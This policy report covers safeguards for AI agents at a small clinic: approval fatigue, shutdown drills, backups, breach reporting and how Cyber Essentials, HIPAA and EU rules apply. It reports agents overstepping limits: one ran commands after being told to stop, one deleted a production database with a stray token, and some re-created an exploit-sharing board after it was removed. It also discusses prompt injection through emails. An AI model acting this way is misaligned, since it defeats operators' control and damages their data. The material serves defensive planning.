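People check an agent's requests less carefully as the requests pile up, so requiring approval for every action is less safe than it looks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with an agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

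An automated check by a second model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was explaining why it had made the check the default in its own product. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own systems, and a receptionist reading an ordinary email may do better than a programmer reading a command. The fall in attention is still a warning for the clinic, where someone who approves all 80 replies in one sitting would have read 50 before reaching the last 30.

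If the testers' rates applied to the clinic, a person who had to approve every reply would stop 13.6% of the dangerous ones. A person who read only the eight replies picked out by the code might stop 17% of the dangerous ones among them. The code would therefore have to pick out four in five dangerous replies for this scheme to stop as many as approving every reply, and both schemes would still miss most of them.

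Evidence on human review is more encouraging in medicine. *For the record* found that human review cut the share of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials had to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. These reviewers expected mistakes and found them constantly, whereas almost all permission requests in programming are harmless. But even careful reviewers have trouble noticing what a draft leaves out.

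People also seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes. The clinic should therefore ask for few approvals and use each one for a significant decision. The approval screen should show the patient's email beside the draft reply, along with the recipient and the exact change to the calendar. The contractor can occasionally insert a bad draft addressed to the invented patient to see whether anyone stops it.

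A supplier may also offer an automated check. This could catch what a tired receptionist misses, but the one in the programming study still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. An automated check can also replace human approval without the clinic noticing. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated checks would become the default for new sessions in most of its apps on several plans, including Team. A clinic that relies on human approval should confirm that it is still turned on.

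### Must a person always be involved?

Two American officials disagreed about how closely people must supervise AI agents at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop, and that his agency was taking this approach. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after cutbacks and with limited contract support. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

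Phogat's position is strongest where a mistake does lasting harm to somebody outside the organisation, such as a traveller or a patient. A person who must approve an action can ask a question that the rules leave out, and can be held accountable for the decision later. But the programming study suggests that a person who approves hundreds of requests adds little protection, and Rojas is right that somebody has to pay for that person's time.

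Even Rojas said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges, and the department he described had trained staff, vetted tools and constant network monitoring. The clinic is also short of people but has none of that monitoring. It should follow Phogat for anything it can't undo, including any free-form reply the model writes. It can follow Rojas for booking changes that send a fixed confirmation, because the patient sees the result and an alert limits how far a fault can spread.

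### Stopping the agent completely

Telling an agent to stop does not reliably stop it. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" to a programming agent, which acknowledged the message and then ran more commands.

The front desk should begin with the supplier's pause button or, if the agent runs on the clinic's own computer, by unplugging that computer's network cable. The practice manager then opens the sealed envelope with the clinic's administrator password and completes the shutdown:

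1. Disable the agent's account in the mail system, the calendar and anywhere else it has one. This blocks new sign-ins. Deleting the account could also delete evidence.
2. Revoke its tokens and keys in those same systems. An access token may still work until it expires, so also remove the account's permission to change the calendar.
3. Close its open sessions with the "sign out everywhere" command, since a program that has already signed in may not need the password again.
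4. Cancel scheduled jobs, queued messages and any mail rules that start the agent. Otherwise, a job set for 7 a.m. could start it again before anyone arrives.

The NCSC's list of the credentials an agent can reach is a useful checklist for this work. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it consists of API keys (passwords for programs), permissions users have granted to apps, SSH keys and signed-in sessions. Turner adds that stopping the agent's program may not be enough, and that operators should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model.

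One measure may not be enough, as OpenAI found. Its agents had used an internal software store as a message board for sharing exploits and passwords. Scientific American reports that the company rebuilt the system, revoked credentials and deleted the board, but the agents re-created it by another method. The clinic's agent is far less capable of this, but a forgotten token or timer could have a similar effect.

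The clinic should rehearse the shutdown during one of the contractor's visits. The contractor schedules a job that will run in 20 minutes and move the invented patient's appointment, then hands the receptionist a one-page card and says that the agent is sending strange replies. The receptionist and the practice manager carry out the shutdown using only the card while the contractor watches and times them. A reasonable target is to finish within ten minutes.

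They then email a request from a test address and wait for the scheduled job. If the email or the job changes the calendar, they have missed a step in the shutdown. An hour later, the contractor checks the calendar's log for any action by the agent's account since the shutdown. The contractor should also try an old token, because the agent's keys may still work after it has stopped.

Staff also need to practise working without the agent. If a receptionist takes three minutes to answer an appointment email and update the calendar, 80 emails take four hours. Staff who dread that work may hesitate to stop the agent, so the practice manager should decide in advance who will handle the emails and which requests can wait. The clinic should repeat the rehearsal every six months and whenever someone new joins the front desk.

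### The PocketOS deletion

A fast shutdown limits ongoing damage, but some damage is done before anyone can react. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes that an agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. The agent used a stray token to send a single deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

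The backups that PocketOS could see were in the same storage volume as the database, so they were lost with it. The newest copy it could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that used PocketOS, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

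Railway later recovered everything. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site. The company also changed its system so that volumes deleted by a program stay recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through its website do.

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says tokens limited to one project already existed, but concedes Railway's design didn't make the right choice obvious.

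Crane also published the agent's "confession", a list of the safety rules it had broken. The model generated this list after the event, and it doesn't establish why the agent acted. The clinic should investigate using its logs instead of asking the agent.

Other Railway customers were less lucky. One lost a volume through the same kind of command on 13 April and asked for help, but a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). A children's science education business that had erased data inside its database, and had no backup of its own, asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. It was told that the cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*).

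### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

If one account can delete both a database and its backups, a single mistake or stolen token can destroy both, however many copies there are. The agent's account, and any token the agent could find, must therefore have no access to the backups. The agent must also have no access to any account that can delete the storage where the backups are kept.

The agent should be barred from reading backups as well as deleting them. In August 2026, Beacon, which supplies customer databases to more than 1,000 charities and other organisations, reported that an intruder had used stolen credentials and probably copied its whole database from backups. The data was encrypted, but ICAEW reports that the intruder may have been able to decrypt it. An agent that can't open the clinic's 12,000 medical histories in the records system shouldn't be able to open them in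 a backup either, and the backup's encryption key should be stored separately.

The clinic should keep a nightly copy of the calendar and records under a separate backup account, and a weekly copy on a drive that the contractor disconnects afterwards. The backup account should impose a delay before anyone can delete the nightly copy. The agent's computer should not store a password for either copy. If the supplier hosts the records system, the clinic should ask where its backups are, who can delete them and whether the clinic can download its own copy.

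With a nightly backup, the clinic loses at most about a day's changes, whereas restoring a three-month-old copy would have lost 13 weeks of appointments, or about 7,800 at 120 a day. Every three months, the contractor should restore a backup to a spare location, count the patients and open a few records, because an untested backup may not work.

### Restoring the calendar

Suppose an instruction hidden in an email on Tuesday at 10 a.m. makes the agent move other patients' appointments, and nobody notices until Wednesday afternoon. Once the agent is off, the contractor saves copies of the logs and the email before changing anything else, then looks for the earliest wrong action, which may have happened long before the alert or complaint that exposed the problem.

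Restoring Monday night's backup over the live calendar would erase nearly two days of genuine bookings along with the damage. The contractor should restore the backup to a separate calendar, list every change the agent's account made after 10 a.m. on Tuesday, and correct only the wrong ones in the live calendar. If no usable backup exists, the confirmation emails can help rebuild the calendar, as they did for PocketOS's customers.

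Meanwhile, the receptionists phone the affected patients, starting with those whose appointments are soonest. Forty calls at three minutes each would take two hours.

Before restarting the agent, the contractor fixes the weakness that let the instruction work, replaces the agent's tokens, and restores its instructions and settings from a clean copy in case the attacker changed them. For the first week or two after the restart, the agent should only draft replies, and a person should send each one.

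### Telling patients, parents and regulators

The clinic may have a legal duty to report the incident even if nobody stole anything. Under the UK's data protection law, the UK GDPR, a personal data breach includes the loss or alteration of data as well as its disclosure. An organisation must report a breach to the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must also tell them without undue delay. For a school, this usually means writing to the parents of younger pupils.

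American clinics covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, must tell affected patients about a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. They must also notify the federal health department in the same period if the breach affects 500 or more people. A thief who used one stolen token to copy the clinic's two-week calendar could therefore trigger both duties.

The British 72-hour deadline includes weekends. If the clinic discovers a breach on Thursday evening, it has until Sunday evening to report it, which may be before the contractor's next visit. The practice manager should have the regulator's form and a draft letter to patients ready, and can send an incomplete report on time and add details later. The letter should say what happened, which data was involved, what the clinic has done and what to watch for, such as a caller who quotes a real appointment to seem genuine.

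Good logs can greatly reduce the number of people an organisation has to contact after a breach. According to ICAEW, Beacon thought it unlikely that it would ever identify exactly which data the intruder had accessed, so it told its customers to assume that all of it had been taken. If logs proved that a thief saw only the two-week calendar, the clinic would not have to contact every patient.

In October 2026, the UK's AI minister said that rules on reporting and disclosing AI incidents were likely to form part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* adds that the government will examine how to report near misses as well as serious incidents. The bill targets essential services and their critical suppliers, so a clinic of 25 people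 may fall outside it. The clinic can still keep its own record of near misses and tell its supplier about any fault that other customers are likely to share.

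## What mandated baseline standards require of an agent

A baseline standard is a short list of minimum security controls that an organisation must meet, or can earn a certificate for meeting. Typical controls are changing default passwords and installing updates promptly. The people who write these standards focus on common attacks and keep the requirements modest so that an organisation without security staff can follow them.

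### How a baseline becomes binding

A list of controls has no legal force until someone with power over the organisation requires it. A legislature can write the list into statute, a customer can put it in a contract, a funder can make it a condition of a grant, and an insurer can refuse to cover organisations that don't meet it.

The NCSC owns the UK's Cyber Essentials certification, and a company called IASME runs it. The assessment questions in IASME's *Cyber Essentials Self-Assessment Preparation Booklet* (2026) include one about why the applicant is applying, with possible answers including a commercial or government contract, a grant, a regulator and an insurer. A clinic that faces none of these demands can choose whether to apply.

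Organisations with a UK head office and a turnover below £20 million can also get cyber insurance with their certificate at no extra charge. The clinic should ask the broker whether the policy covers losses caused by its own AI agent.

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, the clinic answers questions about itself, an owner or board member approves the answers, and an outside certification body marks them. Cyber Essentials Plus adds a technical audit. The current requirements, version 3.3, apply to assessments opened after 26 April 2026. Organisations that had already started had until October to finish under the old version.

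### Which agents the assessment covers

The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) defines a cloud service as one that runs on shared infrastructure, that people reach over the internet through an account, and that stores or processes the organisation's data. It never mentions AI agents, but a clinic's hosted agent that reads patients' emails fits the definition. Every cloud service must be in scope, so the clinic cannot exclude the agent.

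A work email address is enough to count as an account. If a receptionist signs up for an AI assistant with her clinic address and connects the mailbox, the assistant probably becomes part of the assessment, even if the practice manager has never heard of it. The clinic has to list all its cloud services, and its spreadsheet of agents will help with that.

A self-hosted agent counts as software, which in version 3.3 includes extensions, scripts and libraries. Most add-ons therefore count too, although a skill written entirely in plain language is hard to classify. All software must have a vendor that supplies regular security fixes and states when they will end. IASME accepts free and open-source software, but an open-source agent with no published end date might not meet this rule. The clinic should ask its certification body before building on such an agent.

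The clinic could put the agent's computer on a separate network behind a firewall and exclude that network from certification. The clinic's certificate would then show that it covers only part of the organisation. The agent's mail and calendar accounts would still have to comply, and the agent would still have the same access to patients' data.

Version 3.3 also excludes the custom-built parts of web applications. If the clinic commissioned a small web program that lets the agent move only the sender's own appointment, the assessment might not cover that program, even though it does the most to limit the damage from a hidden instruction.

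### The five controls applied to the clinic's agent

The first five rows of the table are the scheme's five controls, and the remaining rows cover further rules and advice that affect an agent. The second and third columns are inferences from the wording of version 3.3, and a certification body could read that wording differently.

| Requirement | Meaning for the agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls: block incoming connections that need no login, and record a reason for each exception | Strangers cannot reach a self-hosted agent's control interface by accident | The strict rule on remote administration covers the firewall's settings, not the agent's |
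| Secure configuration: change default passwords, remove accounts and software that nobody needs | Delete logins that came with the agent and turn off unused agent features | No rule on sandboxes, memory or sharing |
| Security updates: install serious fixes within 14 days | Update a self-hosted agent and its add-ons | A new model or a changed default may not count as a security fix |
| User access control: approve each account, give it unique credentials and only the access it needs | Give the agent its own narrow login | No rule on access tokens or on what each tool may do |
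| Malware protection: run anti-malware software or allow only approved applications | Protect the agent's computer and approve add-ons before installing them | A hidden instruction in an email is not malware |
| Cloud services: include all of them, with multi-factor login for every user | List the hosted agent and protect its administration page | Unclear how the agent's own login can supply a second factor |
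| Third-party accounts: include those the clinic owns | Check the accounts that the contractor, an MSP or an MSP's agent uses | The assessment does not cover the MSP's own computers |
| Backups: recommended, not required | The clinic can pass without any | The agent may be able to delete the only copy of the records |

An organisation that allows changes to its firewall over the internet must document a business need and use either multi-factor login or a short list of permitted addresses combined with well-managed passwords. The clinic would want the same protection for its agent's control interface, but this rule on remote administration applies only to firewalls.

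For other services reachable from outside, IASME accepts a password of at least 12 characters with protection against repeated guessing. The clinic would therefore probably pass with a self-hosted agent's control page on the public internet, provided it recorded a business reason for the open port and set a long password. The private network recommended earlier would be much safer.

Under secure configuration, the clinic must disable any feature that runs files without a user's authorisation. Read broadly, this rule could prohibit an agent from downloading and running a program by itself. It would then be the scheme's closest equivalent to an approval step. But IASME's explanation describes a device setting that automatically runs software from the internet or from external media such as a memory stick, so an assessor may not think to apply the rule to an agent.

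IASME's instruction to disable any service within a cloud product that nobody needs for daily work has a clearer benefit. A school that has no use for the agent builder in its office suite should switch the builder off, which would stop teachers from building agents with access to welfare files.

The rules on accounts are written for human users. One aim of the control is to assign accounts "to authorised individuals only", and IASME's question about least privilege concerns staff and their current jobs. Read literally, the rules make no provision for agent accounts. A sensible interpretation is to treat the agent as a user, with the practice manager as its named owner. The clinic's old shared "admin" login fails however the rules are read, because IASME prohibits shared accounts.

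Malware protection also depends on where the agent runs. The NCSC lets organisations use anti-malware software on Windows and Mac computers, or a list of approved applications on any device. A clinic that runs its agent on a rented Linux server would therefore seem to need the list. It would have to approve each application in advance and block unsigned ones, which would be a useful practice for add-ons. On an ordinary office computer, anti-malware software is enough to meet the requirement, although no antivirus program flagged the malicious "Yahoo Finance" skill that VirusTotal examined.

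### Multi-factor login and automatic failure

According to IASME's *Important Update* (2026), an organisation now automatically fails the whole assessment if one of its cloud services offers multi-factor login and the organisation has not turned it on, even if the supplier charges extra for it. If the agent's supplier sells multi-factor login only with a more expensive plan, the clinic has to buy that plan or find another supplier. A service that offers no multi-factor login does not cause an automatic failure, but the clinic must declare it.

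Every member of the clinic's staff who can open the agent's administration page, the mailbox or the calendar needs a second proof of identity. The emergency administrator account needs one too. IASME's *User Access FAQ Source*, a collection of answers mostly from 2023, says such accounts should use a different form of multi-factor login from other users' accounts. The clinic therefore needs more than the password in its sealed envelope, and could keep a physical security key with it in the safe.

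An agent can't read a login code from a phone. In one of the 2023 answers, IASME requires multi-factor login "where possible" for service accounts, which are for programs rather than people. In another, about accounts that office devices use to send automatic emails, it requires multi-factor login on every account. Neither answer was about AI agents, and both came before the stricter marking.

The NCSC accepts a managed device as a second factor. If the agent runs on the clinic's own computer, the contractor might meet the rule by letting the agent's account sign in only from that computer. A hosted agent usually connects with an access token after a staff member approves the connection, and version 3.3 does not cover that arrangement. The clinic should describe its setup to the certification body and get a written answer before applying.

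Even full compliance would not have stopped the theft of Drift's tokens. The customers had already approved the connection, so the thieves did not need to log in.

### Contractors and MSPs

Any account that the clinic owns is in scope, even when only an outside firm uses it. The contractor's administrator account therefore needs approval, unique credentials and multi-factor authentication. The same should apply to an account that an MSP's agent uses to repair the clinic's computers. The clinic must also be able to show that any remote administration service it buys meets the five controls.

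A laptop that belongs to the contractor or the MSP is out of scope, but the clinic is still responsible for confirming that the laptop is configured safely. The NCSC lets the clinic decide how to do this, which in practice will often mean asking the MSP and keeping its reply. The clinic's assessor will not examine the MSP's central server, which was the weak point in the SimpleHelp attacks.

The clinic also can't hand responsibility for the assessment to its contractor. IASME requires the person responsible for an organisation's IT systems to be a member of that organisation, not an employee of an outsourced provider. In the clinic, that will be the practice manager, who needs to understand the answers well enough to defend them.

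When a supplier hosts the agent, the supplier typically handles firewalls, updates and malware protection, the clinic controls user access, and both work on configuration. The clinic is still responsible for all five controls and needs the supplier's written commitment to do its part, either in the contract or in a document the contract refers to. The supplier's public security page may be enough if the contract refers to it.

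### The 14-day rule

The clinic must install an update within 14 days if the vendor calls the fault critical or high-risk, if the fault scores at least 7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, or if the vendor gives no severity. IASME now fails any applicant that misses this deadline for operating systems, firewalls, applications or their extensions. An agent the clinic hosts itself is an application, and its plug-ins are probably extensions.

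The definition of a fix includes vendor-approved configuration changes, so if an agent's maker warns users to turn off a dangerous setting, the contractor may have to do so within the same 14 days, even though there is nothing to download.

The clinic must also turn on automatic updates where possible. This conflicts with the earlier advice to update a self-hosted agent by hand so that the contractor can check its settings afterwards. But IASME accepts that organisations sometimes need to control updates to critical systems, and lets them describe how else they meet the deadline. The contractor's weekly routine should be enough if somebody covers holidays. The clinic can keep an add-on at a fixed version only until a fix for a serious flaw is released.

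A clinic can meet the 14-day deadline and still be exposed. The deadline for OpenClaw's three serious flaws of January 2026 would have been 12 February, at least three days after code to exploit them became public. The NCSC chose 14 days because it considers a longer delay a serious risk and a shorter one possibly impractical.

The Plus audit tests the rule on a random sample of devices. IASME reports that a few organisations failed this test, updated only the sampled devices and then passed the retest. Auditors now add a new random sample to the retest, and an organisation that fails again loses its basic certificate as well.

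The assessment still applies only to the day the certification body issues the certificate. Since April, the person who signs has also had to accept responsibility for keeping the controls in place while the certificate lasts. This matters for an agent because a supplier can add features or change defaults the week after certification.

### What a certified clinic could still get wrong

The clinic refused the version of its agent that could read 12,000 medical histories and email anyone, but that version could probably pass Cyber Essentials. It would need its own login, current software and a protected administration page, and the clinic would have to state that the agent's task required the records. None of the assessment's questions would reveal that a stranger could make the agent send out those records by emailing it.

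Version 3.3 does not address prompt injection, an agent's tool permissions or which actions should wait for a person's approval. It also does not require the clinic to log what its accounts do. The NCSC strongly recommends backups and advises disconnecting a backup drive when it is not in use, but a business could still hold a certificate if its only backups sat beside its live database, as PocketOS's visible ones did.

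Despite these omissions, the scheme still has some use for an agent, because its rules would remove shared logins, old accounts and default passwords. The next section covers the evidence that such controls reduce harm. However, the clinic should not treat the certificate as approval of its agent, and IASME itself says it gives no assurance that a certified organisation is free from weaknesses.

Singapore has a separate scheme, also called Cyber Essentials, that already covers AI. In April 2025, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore added guidance on finding AI tools that employees use but their employer did not supply, as it explains in *CSA’s Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust Marks expanded to Include Cloud Security* (2025). The agency's more advanced certificate, Cyber Trust, includes a scenario in which an attacker uses malicious prompts to manipulate an organisation's language model.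 The British scheme could adopt both ideas without becoming much longer.

### Who has to follow the other rules

Other rules vary by country and type of organisation. The table also includes the main standards for products and AI systems, because a small operator may rely on its supplier to follow them.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | The operator, if a contract, funder, regulator or insurer requires it | Version 3.3 in use |
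| HIPAA Security Rule (US health data) | The operator, and suppliers that handle patient data for it | In force |
| Proposed revision of that rule | Nobody yet | Final action projected for July 2027 |
| England's cyber security standards for schools | Nobody by statute, though insurance conditions overlap with them | Government expects schools to meet them by 2030 |
| Ohio's law on local government security | The operator | In force |
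| EU NIS2 Directive | Operators and suppliers in listed sectors, mostly above a size threshold | Applies through national laws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The supplier | Some reporting duties apply; most others start in December 2027 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (AI security) | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | Published |
| NIST's work on agents | Nobody among small private and local bodies | Voluntary guidance |

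### American clinics

If the clinic were in the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule would apply to it and to its "business associates", the firms that handle patient data on its behalf. These would normally include the supplier of a hosted agent. The rule would cover the appointment list as well as the medical notes, because the list shows who is a patient.

The rule's technical part dates from 2003, but its wording fits an agent better than the British requirements do. *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), allows a clinic to give access to patient data only to "persons or software programs" that have received access rights. An agent is a software program, so somebody must decide what it may open. The clinic must also record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data, and protect that data from improper alteration.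 It must be able to track each user's identity, which implies that the agent needs its own login.

The rule is less exact about how to do this. It sets no 14-day deadline for updates, and it makes encryption "addressable", meaning a clinic can use a reasonable alternative or document why encryption does not suit its circumstances. It does not specifically require clinics to test an agent against hidden instructions.

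In January 2025, the US health department, HHS, published a proposal to make the rule much stricter. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, list its main demands:

- wider use of encryption and multi-factor login
- an inventory of technology and a map of the network
- a penetration test every year and a scan for weaknesses every six months
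- stronger backup and recovery controls
- written confirmation from business associates, at least once a year, that they have certain safeguards in place

According to JD Supra's *AI Meets HIPAA Security*, clinics would have to inventory AI tools that handle patient data and consider them in their risk analysis. Keeping a list of these agents would then be a legal duty.

HHS considered making allowances for small clinics and decided against it. According to the Federal Register's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), about 90% of health providers are small, and the department thought that exempting them from penetration tests would encourage them to spend less on security and make them more attractive to criminals. It also rejected letting small and rural providers substitute other controls, because they would probably need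 to hire experts to identify suitable ones. That concern is reasonable for a clinic with four hours of IT help a week, although the same clinic would need outside help with the penetration test too.

The department considered a separate standard for email security but decided against it, because it wanted the rule to remain neutral about technology and thought general controls such as encryption and multi-factor login would be enough. That decision matters more for agents because neither control stops prompt injection. A malicious message can arrive over an encrypted connection and reach an agent that has signed in correctly.

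The proposal may never take effect in this form. In March 2026, the director of the HHS office responsible for it said she had not decided which parts, if any, to adopt, according to TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*. The office was still reviewing about 4,700 comments, and more than 100 hospital systems and other health organisations had asked HHS to withdraw the proposal.

In the summer, the government moved the expected date of final action on the proposed Security Rule changes from May 2026 to July 2027 and classified the work as long-term. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, infers that HHS will not act in the coming year, and notes that such dates are usually aspirational. HHS completed a separate revision of its privacy rules in November 2026, but National Law Review's *HHS Issues Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Updates to Enhance Coordination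 of Care* (2026) still forecast the security changes for 2027. The existing rule applies in the meantime, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*.

### Schools in England

The Department for Education's cyber security standards cover risk assessment, staff awareness, accounts, updates and backups. They are guidance, not law, but the department expects schools to meet them by 2030. Many state schools belong to the government's Risk Protection Arrangement instead of buying commercial insurance, and its cover for cyber incidents has required some of the same measures, including offline backups and staff training. A school could therefore need backups to be covered, even though Cyber Essentials does not require them.

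These controls apply to the accounts and computers an agent uses, but they were not designed to limit what an agent does with a parent's email. The department has separate safety expectations for generative AI products. In the first version, published in January 2025, it asked suppliers to protect products against jailbreaking. A school's mail agent also has to resist instructions from people who are not its users.

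Schools that want Cyber Essentials as well face a problem with pupils' accounts. In 2023, IASME told schools that they could still pass, with one non-compliance, if pupils had no multi-factor login. Under the April 2026 booklet, an organisation fails if it has not applied multi-factor login to all users of a cloud service that offers it, and IASME had earlier said explicitly that users include pupils. Young children can't manage codes on a phone, but a school may be able to use its own managed devices as the second factor. This is harder when pupils work at home on a family computer.

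### Local governments and European operators

Ohio's law, section 9.64 of the state's Revised Code, took effect in September 2025. It requires every local government, including townships and school districts, to adopt a cyber security programme that follows generally accepted practice. The state auditor expected counties and cities to comply by January 2026 and all other bodies by July. Local governments must report an incident to the state's homeland security office within seven days and to the auditor within 30. They need a formal vote of their governing body before paying a ransom.

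The law has no exemption for small bodies, so a township with three employees has the same basic duties as a large city. It does not set detailed rules for agents, but it names two frameworks as examples of good practice, one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), known as the CIS controls. *Extending CIS controls to AI, Agent, and MCP environments* (Milburn, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the center published companion guides that apply its controls to language models, agents and tool servers. A township that chose the CIS controls for its programme could use these guides to cover its agent, although the law does not appear to require this.

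Florida also requires local governments to adopt security standards consistent with accepted practice. It gave smaller governments until January 2025, a year longer than larger ones. The extra time helps a village find money in its budget, but the village still has to do the work with far fewer people.

The EU's NIS2 Directive excludes most small organisations. It covers healthcare and other listed sectors, generally from 50 employees upwards. A smaller business can also be covered if both its turnover and its balance sheet exceed €10 million. A clinic with 25 staff would normally be excluded. Each member state can decide whether to include local governments and educational institutions, so a village council may have duties in one country but not in another.

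The directive may still affect a clinic below the threshold. It lists MSPs among the sectors it covers, so an MSP with 50 or more employees must manage its own security risks and report serious incidents. A hospital that falls under the directive must also consider the security of its suppliers, and may put security terms in its contract with the clinic.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would similarly regulate larger MSPs. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports that the government carried the bill over to a new session of Parliament in May 2026, and in October ministers were still discussing what it should contain.

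UK data protection law requires organisations of any size that handle personal data to have security appropriate to the risk. It has no checklist for agents, but the Information Commissioner's Office includes prompt injection in its advice on AI threats, as Osborne Clarke notes, and recommends least privilege, monitoring and supplier checks. A clinic that ignored this advice and then had a breach could find it hard to argue that a Cyber Essentials certificate showed it had done enough.

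### Rules for the firms that make agents

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to sell software and connected devices with a secure default configuration, unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and any weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting.

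This could help a clinic that buys an agent to install on its own computer, because the clinic would no longer have to find the sandbox setting and turn it on. The act does not specify whether "secure" means that a sandbox must be on, but a manufacturer that left it off would have to justify the choice in its risk assessment.

The act may not cover two common ways of using an agent. It generally excludes services that people use only through a website, unless a product they have bought needs the service to work. It also excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects. OpenClaw's users might therefore gain little from the act, even though the tests of OpenClaw's default settings show why a duty covering such settings would be useful.

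ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard, comes closest to a baseline for AI systems. It grew out of a British code of practice, which Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes as voluntary and as the basis for an earlier ETSI specification. The standard covers AI systems from design to disposal and has provisions for both the developers and the organisations that deploy them.

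The standard covers several matters that Cyber Essentials omits. Under it, an AI system should receive only the permissions it needs in other systems, people should be able to oversee it, and operators should monitor its behaviour. A clinic can't carry out the whole standard because much of it concerns how developers build and test models. But the clinic can ask its supplier which parts the supplier follows and make those parts binding by writing them into the contract.

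In the United States, NIST's February 2026 concept paper covers how an agent proves its identity and receives permission to act. In August 2025, NIST also proposed "control overlays", which select and adapt items from its catalogue of security controls for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue, but private clinics and villages do not.

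David Soto, security chief at the cybersecurity company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting". He wants it to amend existing rules to state what each requirement means for an agent. For Cyber Essentials, the changes could begin with a few sentences on whether an agent counts as a user, how its login can meet the multi-factor rule, and who must approve the tools it can use.

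## Whether mandates work and who should carry the duty

Extending Cyber Essentials to cover agents is worthwhile only if the scheme already reduces harm from ordinary attacks. British ministers say it does, and their main evidence is an insurance figure.

### Where the 92% comes from

The figure has risen over time. In 2022, certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, according to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022). The next year's review reported 80% fewer claims, a figure repeated in DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024). By September 2024 the figure was 92%, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024). A month later Feryal Clark, then the cyber security minister, cited it in the anniversary speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* as proof that the scheme works.

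In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, says the 92% figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification. Neither she nor Clark gives the number of claims or policies, or mentions any adjustment for size and sector. If the certified group made only a handful of claims, two or three more could have changed the percentage substantially. In February 2026, DSIT's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals* presented the 92% as last year's result, 17 months after IASME published the same figure.

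The comparison group is also unusual. DSIT describes it as organisations that hold the same insurance policy but no certificate. Eligible certified organisations get the policy free, so the others presumably chose to buy it, perhaps because they expected to need it. Some certified organisations may also fail to claim because they have forgotten they are insured. In DSIT's latest breaches survey, 22% of businesses did not know whether they had cyber insurance.

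The larger problem is that organisations choose whether to apply. Suppose that a certificate has no effect at all, that 1% of well-run organisations make a claim each year, and that 10% of badly run ones do. Well-run organisations are more likely to apply, so the two groups might look like this:

| Invented group | Well run | Badly run | Claims in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 certified | 900 | 100 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
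| 1,000 uncertified | 300 | 700 | 3 + 70 = 73 |

The certified group makes 74% fewer claims even though certification did nothing. For the gap to reach 92%, certification would have to cut the 19 claims to about six, a real reduction of roughly two-thirds. The scheme could therefore be very useful, but the insurance figure can't show how useful it is.

The same effect appears in a finding cited by *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security controls. In that finding, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A login code does not help restore locked files, so the likelier explanation is that organisations with multi-factor login were better run in general and had better means of recovery.

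A simple comparison of certified and uncertified organisations could also make Cyber Essentials look worse than it is, if many of the certified ones are recent victims of an incident. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows medium and large organisations over several years, found that those harmed by an incident were more likely to improve their adherence to the scheme's five controls afterwards.

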